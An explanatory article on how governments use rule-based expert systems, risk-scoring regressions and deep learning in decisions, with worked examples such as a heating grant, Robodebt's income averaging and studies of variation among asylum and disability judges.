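# Expert systems and deep learning in public-sector decisions: consistency, accuracy and the limits of delegated judgement

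## What are expert systems and deep-learning models, and what do agencies use them for?

Public agencies in many countries use software to decide, or to help officials decide, who receives a benefit, which family a social worker visits and how much care a disabled person can buy. An *expert system*, or rule-based system, reaches a result by applying rules that people wrote to the facts of a case. A *learned model* uses a formula that a computer fitted to records of past cases. Learned models range from regressions with a handful of factors to *deep learning*, which uses neural networks with many layers. The *large language models* (LLMs) behind chatbots such as ChatGPT are deep-learning models.

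Agencies hope for quicker decisions that vary less from one official to the next. The usual worry is that officials and the public will no longer be able to see how decisions are reached. Zalnieriute, Bennett Moses and Williams (2019), three Australian legal scholars who studied systems in a range of countries, concluded that automation can both strengthen and weaken the rule of law. They distinguished preprogrammed rules from rules that a computer infers from past data, because the two go wrong in different ways.

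Researchers built the first legal expert systems in the 1970s. TAXMAN, for example, classified company reorganisations under American tax law, and in the 1980s a group at Imperial College London turned the British Nationality Act into a logic program. If-then programs dominated artificial intelligence for decades. The OECD's *How artificial intelligence is accelerating the digital government journey* dates the shift to learned models to this century, when large datasets and faster computers arrived together. In 2017 Google researchers introduced the transformer, the network design that made today's LLMs possible, and in 2022 ChatGPT brought one to the general public. Agencies added the newer tools to the older ones, and they still use coded rules to calculate many benefits.

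### A benefit claim run through written rules

An expert system has three parts. The *facts* describe the case. The *rules* are if-then statements, which people usually draft from a statute or a policy manual. The *inference engine* is the program that brings the two together: it looks for a rule whose conditions the facts satisfy, adds that rule's conclusion to the facts, and goes round again until no rule adds anything new. (Some engines work backwards from the question, and ask the applicant only for facts that a relevant rule needs.)

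Take an invented winter heating grant, for which an agency has coded four rules:

1. If the applicant is at least 66 or receives a disability pension, then the applicant belongs to the protected group.
2. If monthly household income is below €1,400 plus €450 for each member after the first, then the household has a low income.
3. If the applicant belongs to the protected group, the household has a low income and the dwelling is the applicant's main home, then the applicant qualifies.
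4. If the applicant qualifies, then the grant is €60 a month for a home with electric heating and €45 for any other.

Ms Varga is 71 and lives with her adult son in her only home, which has gas heating. Together they have €1,780 a month. The engine leaves this record:

| Rule | Facts it used | Conclusion it added |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Age 71 | Protected group |
| 2 | Income €1,780; two members, so a limit of €1,850 | Low income |
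| 3 | Protected group; low income; main home | Qualifies |
| 4 | Qualifies; gas heating | €45 a month |

This record is called the *trace*, and it contains most of what a decent decision letter needs. Suppose the son had received a one-off bonus of €100 in the month of the claim. The household's income would then be €1,880, rule 2 would fail, and Ms Varga would get nothing. From the trace, she could see that the claim was refused because the income was €30 over the limit, and she could argue that a single bonus is not monthly income.

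The trace would not show her that whoever coded rule 2 had to decide, before she applied, whether a son who studies in another city for nine months of the year is a "member" of the household. It would prove that the software followed its rules, but not that the rules match the statute. Thousands of intersecting rules can also be more than a person can follow, however plain each rule is by itself, as Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration*.

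### A similar claim scored by a learned model

The same agency pays some households too much, because incomes change and people report the change late. No statute lists the signs of a claim that has gone wrong, so there is nothing to code. What the agency does have is 10,000 old claims that its reviewers checked, each with a note of whether the reviewer found an overpayment. From these it fits a *logistic regression*, one of the simplest learned models, to estimate the probability p that a review of a new claim would find one:

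p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + b₃x₃)))

The x's are facts about the household. Here x₁ is the number of times its income changed in the past year, x₂ is 1 if any member is self-employed and 0 otherwise, and x₃ is the number of years it has claimed without a recorded error. The b's are weights. The inner bracket is a weighted sum, which can be any number, positive or negative, and the rest of the formula converts it to a number between 0 and 1.

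*Training* means finding the weights. The computer starts with arbitrary weights, calculates p for every old claim and compares the result with what the reviewer found. It then shifts the weights slightly to raise p for the claims with an overpayment and lower it for the others, and repeats this until no shift improves the results. Statisticians call this maximising the likelihood, which is the probability that the formula gives to the whole set of recorded outcomes. Suppose training ends with b₀ = −3.0, b₁ = 0.4, b₂ = 1.1 and b₃ = −0.2.

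Mr Lind's household matches Ms Varga's on every fact that the four rules use. But his son drives his own taxi, the household's income changed four times last year, and it has had two clean years. The sum is −3.0 + 1.6 + 1.1 − 0.4 = −0.7, which gives p = 0.33. This is a *risk score*, an estimate of how likely a stated event is. If the son drew a salary and everything else stayed the same, the sum would be −1.8 and the score 0.14. The agency reviews every claim above a *threshold* of 0.30, so it reviews Mr Lind's.

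An auditor can still read this model. A weight of 1.1 means that self-employment multiplies the odds of an overpayment by about three (e^1.1 ≈ 3.0). Anyone can question that weight, but the only available justification is that self-employment went together with overpayments in the old files. If the scores match real frequencies, Mr Lind's 0.33 means that two out of three households with his score have claimed correctly, and it doesn't establish whether he has. Somebody also has to choose the threshold, because the data don't determine it. A threshold of 0.10 would catch more overpayments but disturb many more people who had done nothing wrong.

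The agency wants to predict all overpayments, but its files record only those that a reviewer found. These recorded overpayments are a *proxy target*, meaning that the model learns to predict them in place of what the agency wants to know. If reviewers used to look harder at taxi drivers than at clerks, b₂ partly reflects that habit.

### What deep learning changes

A neural network is, roughly, many small formulas like Mr Lind's linked together. Each unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes it through a simple curve. The outputs of one row of units, a *layer*, become the inputs of the next. Deep learning uses many layers and can have billions of weights. Training works on the same principle as before, by repeatedly comparing the output with the known answer and adjusting the weights.

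In Mr Lind's score b₂ was the weight for self-employment, but in a deep network that examines aerial photographs no single weight stands for "swimming pool", because what any pixel contributes depends on the pixels around it and on every layer above. An engineer could print out all the weights and still have no rule to show a judge. Explanations have to come from outside the network, for instance from altering the input and watching how the output changes. Rystrøm and colleagues note that such explanations only approximate how the network reached its result. Agencies accept this loss of transparency because a photograph or a handwritten letter does not arrive as separate variables like x₁, x₂ and x₃, and simple formulas do badly on such material. So deep learning in government is mainly used for text, images and sound.

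An LLM is a deep network whose developer trained it to predict the next word, or piece of a word, across an enormous body of text. The training is general, so the agency directs the model with instructions in ordinary language, such as to summarise a file, answer a question or draft a letter. This makes an LLM easy to adopt, but the training happens outside the agency. The agency could list the 10,000 claims behind its regression, but it usually cannot inspect the text behind its LLM. An LLM can also write fluently and still be wrong. New York City's MyCity chatbot, for example, wrongly told businesses that they could take a cut of their workers' tips. A developer can also connect an LLM to databases and other software so that it carries out a series of steps, a combination usually called an *agent*. Estonia is rebuilding its government chatbot, Bürokratt, in this way.

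### What agencies run under the name of AI

Many of the tools that governments list as AI resemble one of the two invented examples more than they resemble ChatGPT. People also define the terms differently. The OECD notes that some people would not call rule-based systems AI at all. Coglianese, in *A Framework for Governmental Use of Machine Learning*, limits the term "machine learning" to algorithms that find patterns without a person specifying the form of the model or its key variables. That would exclude the heating agency's regression, which Rystrøm and colleagues would count as learned. Rystrøm and colleagues also reviewed 91 widely cited papers on AI in public administration and found that 50 had too little detail to tell what kind of system they were about.

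Coded rules are common among the systems for which details are available. Australia's Attorney-General's Department has described most automated decision-making in the federal government as "relatively simple rules‑based systems". *Automated decision making and public reporting under the Freedom of Information Act*, a review by the country's information regulator, the OAIC, quotes that description and counts 64 statutes with provisions for automated decisions. The platforms that determine benefit eligibility in Florida, Texas and California are also hand-coded. The Dutch government's public Algorithm Register describes a decision tree built from business rules that helps the health inspectorate choose which new care providers to look at first.

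Agencies also use simple regressions for important decisions. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool, probably the best-known risk score in social services, rates reports of child neglect in a Pennsylvania county from 1 to 20. Rystrøm and colleagues, relying on the tool's 2017 documentation, describe it as a logistic regression, the same kind of formula as Mr Lind's but with more factors.

LLMs are a recent addition to the tools agencies use. The OECD's *Trends and early lessons from the use of AI across functions of government* reviewed 200 uses, not a representative sample, and found that tax and procurement offices rely heavily on rule-based systems. It also cites a 2025 count in which only 61 of 1,343 public-sector uses in a European Commission database were generative AI, the class of tools that includes LLMs. That share has probably risen. The American federal inventory for 2025 lists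 3,611 uses, and GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) says common ones include summarising text, running chatbots and predictive modelling. However, *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), from the Washington think tank Brookings, found that nearly 60% of the uses with a known status were still pilots or had not yet reached deployment.

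Three examples show how agencies use deep learning. The US Department of Veterans Affairs lists summarising clinical data among its high-impact uses. The Netherlands Court of Audit has piloted a generative tool that answers the public's questions about its audit reports and cites its sources. The French tax authorities use object recognition on aerial photographs to find undeclared swimming pools. A trial in nine regions that began in October 2021 found more than 20,000. Press reports put the error rate at about 30%, with solar panels among the objects mistaken for pools, so a match justifies further investigation by an official but not a tax bill.

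### How much the tool settles

An agency can delegate more or less of a decision to a tool, whichever technique the tool uses. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automated Decision-making* (2025), official guidance for Australian agencies, lists systems that make a decision, recommend one, supply commentary on the law, summarise material or establish facts. These uses, plus the ranking of cases, can be grouped into four degrees of delegation, and Mr Lind's score of 0.33 could be used at any of them.

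The tool *informs* if its score appears beside a claimant's file and the official decides how much weight to give it. It *ranks* if the agency sorts 8,000 open claims by score and its reviewers, who have time for 500, start at the top. It *recommends* if the screen shows a proposed action, such as "suspend payment", that an official has to accept or refuse. It *decides* if the payment stops without any official considering the case. In the first three roles the tool is a *decision aid*, meaning that an official sees its output and may follow or reject it. In the fourth, it produces an *automated decision*. An *override* occurs when an official departs from the tool's result.

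Ranking is easy to underrate because it gives the agency no advice about Mr Lind in particular, but his place in the queue determines whether a reviewer ever opens his file. American rules show how such a tool can escape notice. In 2024 agencies had to give details of AI that could "control or significantly influence" outcomes in matters of rights or safety. In 2025 the test became whether the output was "the principal basis" for the outcome, which a ranking seldom is, since a person always takes the next step. Brookings matched the two inventories and found 32 uses that were flagged in the first but not the second, including machine-learning tools that triage threats at FBI field offices. For more than half of the 32, the agency's reason was that the tool was not the principal basis for a decision.

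How far an agency may delegate depends largely on *discretion*, the choice that the law leaves to an official within set limits. The Ombudsman's guide lists the usual signs of discretion: a statute offers several options, provides that the decision-maker "may" act, or sets a broad standard such as a "fit and proper person" or the public interest. Suppose the heating law also let the agency waive the income limit where refusal would cause serious hardship. An expert system cannot test for hardship until somebody defines it. The programmers can have the system stop and pass the case to an official. If they instead code a definition, such as savings below €500, the system applies the same test to every applicant, and officials lose the choice that the legislature gave them. A learned model could estimate how officials ruled on hardship in the past, but that is different from considering whether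 this applicant would suffer it.

### Four qualities of a decision

"Better decisions" can mean several things. The Ombudsman's guide asks agencies to check that people have a way to seek review and, separately, that decisions are "legal, accurate, fair and consistent". These four qualities need to be assessed separately, because a tool can improve one and damage another.

A decision is *consistent* if equivalent cases get the same result, whoever handles them and on whatever day. Unwanted variation between decisions in equivalent cases is *noise*. A decision is *accurate* if the result fits the facts or, where it rests on a forecast, if the forecast comes true. Error that runs in one direction on average, overall or for a particular group, is *bias*. A decision is *lawful* if the agency had the power to make it, applied the right rule and followed the required steps. A decision is *open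 to challenge*, or *contestable*, if the person affected can in practice get errors corrected and obtain the *reasons*, meaning the facts, rules and judgements behind it, in a form that someone can check. A right of appeal that nobody can afford to use does not meet this test.

Suppose a programmer types €350 instead of €450 in rule 2. The limit for two people drops from €1,850 to €1,750, and the system refuses Ms Varga and every other two-person household between those amounts. Because it applies the same wrong rule to everyone, its decisions are biased against people who do not live alone but contain no noise. Australia's Robodebt scheme had a similar problem on a national scale when it averaged welfare recipients' incomes by a standard calculation. According to the OECD, the scheme issued 470,000 incorrect debt notices, and a Royal Commission found that the method did not comply with the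 income provisions of the Social Security Act.

A decision can just as easily be accurate but unlawful. If the agency stops Mr Lind's grant because of his score, and a review later shows that he was overpaid, the agency was right about the money. It still acted unlawfully if the statute requires evidence of an overpayment first. Two officials who reach opposite conclusions on the same hardship plea may both be acting lawfully, each with careful written reasons that a tribunal can examine, but an applicant's outcome still depends on which official handles the case.

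A decision can also be consistent, accurate and lawful without the person affected being able to tell. The OAIC observes that people who don't know how an agency reached a result can only take it at face value. If Ms Varga had lost her grant because of the bonus, a letter reading "refused: income too high" would have been true, but she would have needed to know the €1,850 figure to argue about the bonus.

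## How much do officials' decisions vary without such tools?

An agency could measure how much its officials' decisions vary by giving the same file to several of them and comparing their answers. Few agencies do, since it means paying several people to do one person's work. Most of the evidence comes from places where clerks assign real cases at random or by rotation. If a clerk assigns 2,000 claims at random to ten officers, 200 each, every officer receives about the same mix of strong, weak and invented claims. One officer may still grant 30% and another 35% by chance. But chance can't plausibly explain rates of 30% and 70%, so those officers must be judging claims differently.

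Without random assignment, the same gap would be very weak evidence that judges differ. Asylum seekers usually file near where they live, and people from one country tend to settle in the same cities, according to *Asylum Success Still Varies Widely Among Immigration Judges* (2024) by TRAC, a nonprofit project that analyses American government records. A judge in San Francisco who denies more claims than a judge in New York may simply see weaker ones. GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, adjusted for nine such factors, including nationality and legal representation, across 19 immigration courts. It still found applicants in San Francisco 12 times more likely to win than those in Atlanta. However, an adjustment can only remove recorded differences, so comparisons within a single office are more convincing.

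### Asylum claims

Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag (2007), in *Refugee Roulette*, compared asylum officers' grant rates using 133,000 decisions by 884 officers in eight regional offices. They included only applicants from eleven countries that produce many successful claims, left out officers with fewer than 50 such cases, and compared each officer with the average for their own office. They called an officer an outlier only if their grant rate was more than 50% above or below that average. In an office that grants 40% of claims, this means below 20% or above 60%.

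Even by this generous test, the share of officers who were outliers ranged from 2% in one office to 51% in another. Average grant rates don't explain the difference, since an office that granted 35% of claims had 6% outliers, while one that granted 38% had 35%. In the least consistent office, officers' grant rates for Chinese claims ranged from 0% to 68%, and one officer granted none of the 273 they decided.

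Claims that an asylum officer does not grant usually go to an immigration court, where the pattern was much the same. In Miami, one judge granted asylum to 5% of Colombians and another to 88%. In Los Angeles, one judge granted 9% of 117 Chinese claims and a colleague granted 81% of 118. We can calculate a minimum error rate for the Los Angeles judges if we assume that every claim has one right answer and that both judges heard the same mix of claims, t% of which deserved asylum. The first judge then got at least |t − 9|% of cases wrong and the second at least |81 − t|%. These add up to at least 72 whatever t is, so the judges' average error rate was at least 36%. The figures don't show which judge made the mistakes. As Ramji-Nogales and colleagues point out, a judge far from the average may be the one deciding fairly.

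They also found that female judges granted 53.8% of asylum claims and male judges 37.3%, although a judge's sex is irrelevant under asylum law. The gap persisted when they controlled for other factors.

The spread is just as wide in recent data. TRAC's *Immigration Court Asylum Grant Rates Cut in Half* (2025) covers the six years to August 2025, in which San Francisco judges granted between 4.8% and 97.1% of claims and New York City judges between 2.6% and 92.4%. These ranges somewhat overstate the typical difference, because they compare the two most extreme judges in a large court. The national grant rate also fell from over 50% to 19% during the period, so a judge's figure partly reflects when he or she sat. Neither effect is nearly large enough to explain a gap of about 90 percentage points.

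### Disability hearings

Lawyers had seen similar variation before the asylum findings, which Taylor described as déjà vu in *Refugee Roulette in an Administrative Law Context*. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues themselves cite a 1972 study of 252 officials who heard appeals against refused disability benefits. Nineteen of them reversed the refusal in 66% to 80% of cases, while 26 did so in 21% to 30%.

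The US Social Security Administration (SSA) pays disability benefits to people whose medical condition keeps them from substantial paid work for at least a year. If it refuses a claim, the claimant can eventually have a hearing before an administrative law judge, and SSA policy is to assign hearings by rotation. In fiscal year 2023, judges who closed more than 200 cases allowed 57% of claims on average, but individual rates ranged from 6% to 95%, according to the SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Administrative Law Judges with the Highest and Lowest Allowance Rates* (2025). One office had a judge who allowed 91% and another who allowed 21%.

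GAO's *Social Security Disability* (2017) gives a better idea of the ordinary spread because it sets aside the most extreme judges. GAO modelled decisions from 2007 to 2015, holding constant the claimant's impairment and age, the hearing office and other factors. It estimated that a judge at the 95th percentile of generosity was 46 percentage points more likely to allow a typical claim than one at the 5th. SSA officials told GAO that this was unsurprising, given how complex the appeals are and how much discretion judges have. The last two steps of the legal test, which call for the most judgement, ask whether the claimant could still do a past job, or any other that exists in significant numbers. SSA made 29% of its disability decisions at those steps in 2000 and 49% in 2014.

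### Two inspectors in one kitchen

Comparing judges' grant rates misses some of the inconsistency between them, because two judges who each allow 57% of claims might allow claims from quite different people. To detect this, both judges have to decide the same case.

Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, measured how often food safety inspectors disagree about the same restaurant. For *Does Peer Review Work?* (2017), he ran a randomised trial with the public health department of Seattle and King County. Half of its inspectors spent about four months in a peer-review programme while the other half worked as usual. In the programme, pairs of inspectors visited a restaurant together, recorded health code violations separately, and then discussed where they differed. They disagreed 60% of the time, and differences between restaurants cannot explain this because both inspectors saw the same kitchen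 at the same time.

### When perfect consistency makes things worse

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, with Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, explains in *Noise* (2021) how variation adds to error. Take each decision's distance from the correct answer, square it, and average the squares. The result is the *mean squared error*, and it splits exactly into two parts:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

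Bias is the average decision minus the correct one, and noise is the standard deviation of the decisions, or their typical distance from their own average. Bias² and noise² (the *variance*) add up to the mean squared error because each error is the decision's difference from the average plus the average's difference from the correct decision. Squaring that sum also produces a cross term, but it averages zero because the decisions' differences from their average cancel out.

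Suppose that the correct award in a case is 100 and that five officials assess it independently:

| Award | Error (award − 100) | Error squared | Distance from average (award − 102) | Distance squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | −20 | 400 | −22 | 484 |
| 90 | −10 | 100 | −12 | 144 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | −2 | 4 |
| 110 | 10 | 100 | 8 | 64 |
| 130 | 30 | 900 | 28 | 784 |
| **Average: 102** | **2** | **300** | **0** | **296** |

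The officials' bias is 2 and their variance is 296, so their mean squared error is 2² + 296 = 300. Nearly all of this error is noise, since their average award is almost right. A machine that always awarded 80 would be perfectly consistent, but its bias of −20 would give it a mean squared error of 400, which is worse than the officials'. A machine that always awarded 85 would do better than the officials, with an error of 225. In this case, any fixed award between 83 and 117 would be an improvement, because it would be within about 17 (the square root of 300) of the correct award of 100.

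The formula weighs an overpayment of 20 the same as an underpayment of 20. A legislature may want to weigh errors differently, because sending a refugee back to be tortured is worse than admitting someone with a false story. Bias is also harder to calculate than noise, because an agency needs to know the correct answers to calculate bias but not to calculate noise. In bail and child protection, researchers can check decisions against later events, but a government rarely learns what happened to an asylum seeker it deported. An asylum agency can therefore know that its noise has fallen without knowing whether its total error has fallen too.

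Immigration judges denied 94% of asylum claims in June 2026, according to TRAC's *Asylum Denials Rise to 94% Amid the Remaking of the Immigration Court* (2026). Over two fiscal years, 279 judges had been fired or resigned. Of the 130 who decided cases throughout 2021 to 2026, three-quarters had become stricter, by an average of 33 percentage points. When judges grant so few claims, they have little room to differ from one another, and an auditor who looked only at the small spread could easily mistake it for better judging.

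### Which differences are justified?

Some variation is intended when the law gives officials discretion. The political scientist Michael Lipsky wrote the classic account of this discretion in *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), a study of teachers, police officers, welfare workers and others who deal with the public directly. Discretion lets them adapt their decisions to circumstances that the rules did not foresee. Whoever drafted the income limit for the heating grant probably wasn't thinking of a son's one-off bonus, and an official with power to waive the limit could do so after looking at Ms Varga's situation. Pokharel, Das and Fowler argue more generally in *Budgeting Discretion* (2026) that caseworkers have local knowledge that no central rule can fully encode.

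Kenneth Culp Davis, an American scholar of administrative law, stressed the danger of discretion in *Discretionary Justice* (1969). An official who is free to be merciful to Ms Varga is equally free to refuse her neighbour out of dislike, or for no reason. Davis accepted that agencies need some discretion, but he wanted them to give up what they did not need and confine the rest with published rules and openly stated reasons. Lipsky saw the problem too. *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) summarises his view that these services also find it hard to improve quality, because extra capacity goes into handling more cases in the same way.

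Lipsky's argument justifies only some of the measured variation. An officer who responds to circumstances will decide different cases differently. But if ten officers all do this well and receive the same mix of cases, their average decisions should be similar. Responding to circumstances therefore explains variation within one officer's caseload, but does little to explain why one judge allows 91% of claims and a colleague in the same office allows 21%.

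The SSA inspector general was less concerned about such gaps. Its staff interviewed 27 hearing-office employees, who mentioned local healthcare, the volume of medical records and regional industries, as well as judges' different readings of evidence. The local factors can explain why one office allows more claims than another, but they can't explain much of a gap between judges in an office that rotates its cases. The inspector general also reported that SSA's Appeals Council had found the outliers' decisions "generally accurate". The council asks whether substantial evidence supports a decision and whether the judge made a legal error or abused discretion. In a close case, either an allowance or a refusal can pass that test. So although the finding is good evidence that most of the decisions were lawful, it is weak evidence that claimants with equivalent cases got equivalent results.

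A more useful check is to see what the variation correlates with. Pokharel and colleagues did this with records from homelessness services in St. Louis, where caseworkers place households in emergency shelter or in scarcer transitional housing. The researchers inferred the usual placement rule from the data and looked at when caseworkers departed from it. Departures towards a type of housing were more common when people had recently moved out of it. That is a defensible reason, although it disadvantages families who arrived before the places opened. Departures also peaked on Mondays and early in the fiscal year. This looks more like noise, since a family's need does not depend on the calendar, but Pokharel and colleagues warn that staffing and intake schedules could produce the same pattern. To tell which it is, one would need to know whether the families who arrive on Mondays differ from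 those who arrive later in the week.

Two conscientious people can still reach different conclusions from the same evidence. Asylum officers have to judge whether an applicant is telling the truth, and Ramji-Nogales and colleagues expected more variation there than on points of law, though within a fairly narrow range. Washington University in St. Louis' *Repairing the U.S. asylum system* reports a reply to their study by the immigration scholar Stephen Legomsky, who cautioned against drastic responses and argued that some inconsistency has to be accepted. That is a sound objection to giving judges quotas, which Ramji-Nogales and colleagues also reject, but it doesn't justify deciding a case differently because of which judge was assigned to it.

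### What agencies achieve with training and review

Coglianese and Lai (2022) argue in *Assessing Automated Administration* that a new tool should be judged by whether it does better than the people who now do the task. They add that training and supervising staff can be expensive or ineffective. That is true of some programmes, but an agency that makes inconsistent decisions should still compare software with the best it could do by other means, not only with its present performance.

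In King County's peer-review trial, Ho compared more than 28,000 inspections that staff from both groups carried out on their own. Inspectors in the peer-review group recorded 17% to 19% more violations than the control group, and differences between inspectors appeared to shrink. Managers also learned from the joint visits which items in the health code confused people, and the department wrote guidance on those items. The department later made peer review standard practice. The trial does not establish whether all the additional violations were real.

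SSA tried a larger programme from about 2010. It retrained its judges, reviewed the past decisions of outliers (an average of 99 cases per review), and gave judges software called "How MI Doing?" that let them compare their decisions with those of others. The software gave feedback on past work but no advice on the current case. According to GAO, the gap between generous and strict judges on a typical claim narrowed by 5 percentage points between 2007 and 2015, which officials credited to training and quality checks.

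Judges' allowance rates fell much more than their spread narrowed. Hoynes, Maestas and Strand (2023), in *Social Security Disability Reform and Implications for Employment*, report that the median allowance rate fell from 65% to 45% over the same years. They used the random assignment of cases to separate the causes. Training lowered the rate of long-serving judges by 2.1 percentage points, and an individual review lowered a judge's rate by 4.5 points. Newly hired judges were stricter still, and those who arrived in 2015 had an allowance rate 13.9 points below that of long-serving judges. Together, turnover and the reforms explained 28% to 36% of a 22-point fall in the overall rate, and changes in the cases explained almost none.

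It is hard to say whether the stricter decisions were more accurate. Hoynes and colleagues estimate that refusing borderline claimants raised their chance of being in work four years later by 22 percentage points, so some of them could evidently work. But most still had no job, and those who had one earned little.

Training and supervision don't guarantee consistency either. In the period Ramji-Nogales and colleagues studied, every new asylum officer took a five-week course, each office held four hours of training a week, and a supervisor reviewed every decision. The office with 2% outliers and the office with 51% both followed these procedures.

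Such programmes are also easy to cut. SSA spent at least $11 million on five kinds of quality review in fiscal year 2016 but had not evaluated which of them worked. GAO found that SSA cut back two of the five that year to move staff onto delayed claims. TRAC found that an earlier campaign in the immigration courts, backed by the attorney general, seemed to reduce the differences between judges while it lasted. The differences later widened, and TRAC suspects that pressure to clear the backlog left judges less time for training and for discussing hard cases.

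## Do coded rules make decisions more consistent?

An expert system gives the same result every time it receives the same facts. Training and peer review narrow the differences between officials, but coded rules remove one source of difference because officials no longer apply the rules themselves.

Before computers, Dutch student grants depended partly on officials' personal judgement. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes how officials estimated the incomes of shopkeepers who kept poor accounts, and might give a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. Occasionally the head of the department saw a student arrive by car and decided that anyone who could afford a car could pay for his own education. A program that calculates grants from parents' income can't penalise a student for a car it has no record of, but it also can't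 telephone students to ask how they are getting on, as officials did.

Whether decisions improve overall depends on how people turn the law into code and on the facts they enter.

### From statute to code

*The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* (Sergot, Sadri and colleagues, 1986) describes the best-known early demonstration, a program built at Imperial College London as an experiment and never intended to become a working system. Fariba Sadri, then a student, translated most of the Act into code in two months in the summer of 1983, without expert legal help.

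The work starts with choosing which provisions to code. The group picked this Act because it was fairly self-contained, consisted largely of definitions and had no case law yet. They coded about 50 of its 73 pages. The omitted pages were mostly amendments to other statutes, criminal offences and decisions at the discretion of the Secretary of State. A benefits agency can't choose its statute for convenience, and it may also have to deal with tax law and decades of court judgments.

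Next, the programmers turn each provision into a conclusion with a list of conditions. The Act's first clause makes a child born in the UK a citizen if either parent is a citizen or has settled there. In the program it reads roughly like this:

Person x becomes a citizen on date y, under section 1(1), if

- x was born in the UK on date y,
- y is no earlier than the day the Act took effect, and
- x has a parent who qualifies on date y.

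Two more rules define a parent who qualifies, one for citizens and one for settled residents.

Sadri's first version had no date or section number in its conclusion. She had to add both because a later subsection depends on them. Under other parts of the Act, a man is the father only of his legitimate children, but a child can become legitimate if the parents later marry. So a man can become a child's father under the Act years after the birth. The rules had to specify who was a parent on a particular date, which meant changing every rule that mentioned parents.

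The Act does not define vague terms such as good character, reasonable excuse or sufficient knowledge of English. The program left these conditions open and gave a qualified answer, for example that Peter is a citizen if he is of good character. This is faithful to the Act, but somebody still has to judge Peter's character. A rule of thumb drawn from past cases, such as no criminal convictions in ten years, would settle Peter's case, though Sergot and colleagues warn that such rules are not guaranteed to cover every case. An agency with a million claims still has reason to prefer the rule of thumb, because it leaves fewer cases for staff to judge.

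The group handled discretion in a similar way. One clause lets the Secretary of State treat a twelve-month limit as six years in special circumstances. The group wrote one rule for the ordinary case and another for the special case, which adds the condition that the Secretary of State has decided to apply it. A person still exercises the discretion, and the software works out the consequences.

A programmer also has to decide what happens when a fact is missing. Prolog, the programming language the group used, treats a statement as false if the program cannot prove it. This works well for most exceptions, since the general rule should apply unless there is evidence that an exception does, but it fails for abandoned babies. Under the Act, a newborn found abandoned in the UK counts as the child of a qualifying parent "unless the contrary is shown". If nobody knows who the parents are, the program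 cannot prove that the baby has a qualifying parent, so it concludes that the baby has none. It then treats the contrary as shown and refuses citizenship to the child whom the clause protects. Sergot and colleagues avoided this by requiring positive evidence that neither parent qualified, which the program requests only once both parents have been identified.

The inputs need definitions too. The program could get a fact from the user, a database, a calculation or an expert on some other statute. For the invented heating grant, someone would have to specify whether "monthly income" means income before or after tax, and in which month, because these details can determine who gets the money.

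Sergot and colleagues tried the program on a limited number of real and imaginary people. They explain that no amount of testing can establish that the program matches the law. Programmers can rigorously derive a program from its specification, but they have no equally rigorous way to show that the specification matches the law, so someone has to read the statute and judge whether it does.

Finally, the code has to change when the law does. Early on, the group could restructure the rules fairly easily, but once there were hundreds, even a minor change could force a major rewrite. Whether it did depended on how convenient the programmers' earlier choices turned out to be, which was largely luck. The complete translation had about 500 rules, and the group had about 150 of them running by the end of 1983.

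### What an agency gains

The nationality program could show users in detail how it reached a conclusion. In one example, Peter was born in the UK on 3 May 1983, his father is William, and the program concludes that Peter is a citizen under section 1(1). A user who types "how" sees the rule and the facts that satisfied it, and can type "how" again to see where any of those facts came from. If the user types "why" when the program requests the father's name, it shows which rule needs the name. An official who refuses a claim from memory may be unable to give as full an account.

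Coding a law can also reveal gaps in it. If an abandoned baby's parents turn up years later and neither qualifies, the program must withdraw its conclusion that the child is a citizen. The Act has no provision for this, and Sergot and colleagues suspect that its drafters did not foresee it. They suggest that legislators could use such programs to test bills, which would be useful even if no agency used the programs.

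Some agencies now use coded rules to make most of their decisions. *Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020) reports that a computer made 77% of Dutch decisions on child benefit applications in 2014, and about 90% of those on the 11 million tax returns that people file each year. These figures measure how much work the software does, not how many of its decisions are correct. Bovens and Zouridis wrote in 2002 that information technology had "virtually" perfected the implementation of the law. To measure any gain in consistency, an agency could give the same applications to several officials, with and without the software, and compare both sets of results with a careful review of each file.

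Such a test would probably still find some noise, because officials can enter different facts. In Ms Varga's case, one official might count her son's one-off bonus as income and another might leave it out. The software would then correctly calculate a refusal from the first entry and an award from the second. Some of these differences are deliberate. According to Zouridis and colleagues, Dutch officials who typed forms into early decision systems could still adjust the information to get the outcome they wanted.

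### Robodebt: the wrong rule applied to everyone

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, had a more basic problem than inconsistent inputs. People's benefits depended on their income in each fortnight, but the tax office's records gave their annual income. The welfare agency compared these records with what people had reported and asked them to explain any discrepancy. If they didn't reply or couldn't produce old payslips, the software could spread the annual figure evenly over the fortnights and recalculate their benefits from the average.

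Suppose a woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights. She then loses her job and spends the next 13 fortnights on a benefit of $600 a fortnight, with no other income, and reports all of this correctly. The benefit has a *free area* of $200, so the first $200 of income each fortnight does not reduce the payment. It also has a *taper* of 50%, so each dollar above $200 reduces the payment by 50 cents. She earned $26,000 in the year, an average of $1,000 a fortnight.

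| Each fortnight on benefit | Actual income | Averaged income |
|---|---|---|
| Income | $0 | $1,000 |
| Income above the free area | $0 | $800 |
| Reduction at 50% | $0 | $400 |
| Correct payment, on this income | $600 | $200 |
| Amount she received | $600 | $600 |
| Apparent overpayment | $0 | $400 |
| **Apparent debt over 13 fortnights** | **$0** | **$5,200** |

The agency would therefore demand $5,200 from someone who owed nothing. Rerunning her case would give the same result, and the trace would show no arithmetic error.

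Averaging would have given the right total if she had claimed all year and earned between $200 and $1,400 every fortnight, because in that range every extra dollar reduces the benefit by the same 50 cents. It fails when someone earns well for part of the year and claims only in the rest, as is very common with unemployment benefits. Their average income is higher than what they earned while claiming, so the errors mostly understate the benefit they were due.

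When payslips were missing, the software made things worse by treating the average as the person's actual income. This resembles the problem of the abandoned babies, where the program took missing information about the parents as proof that they did not qualify.

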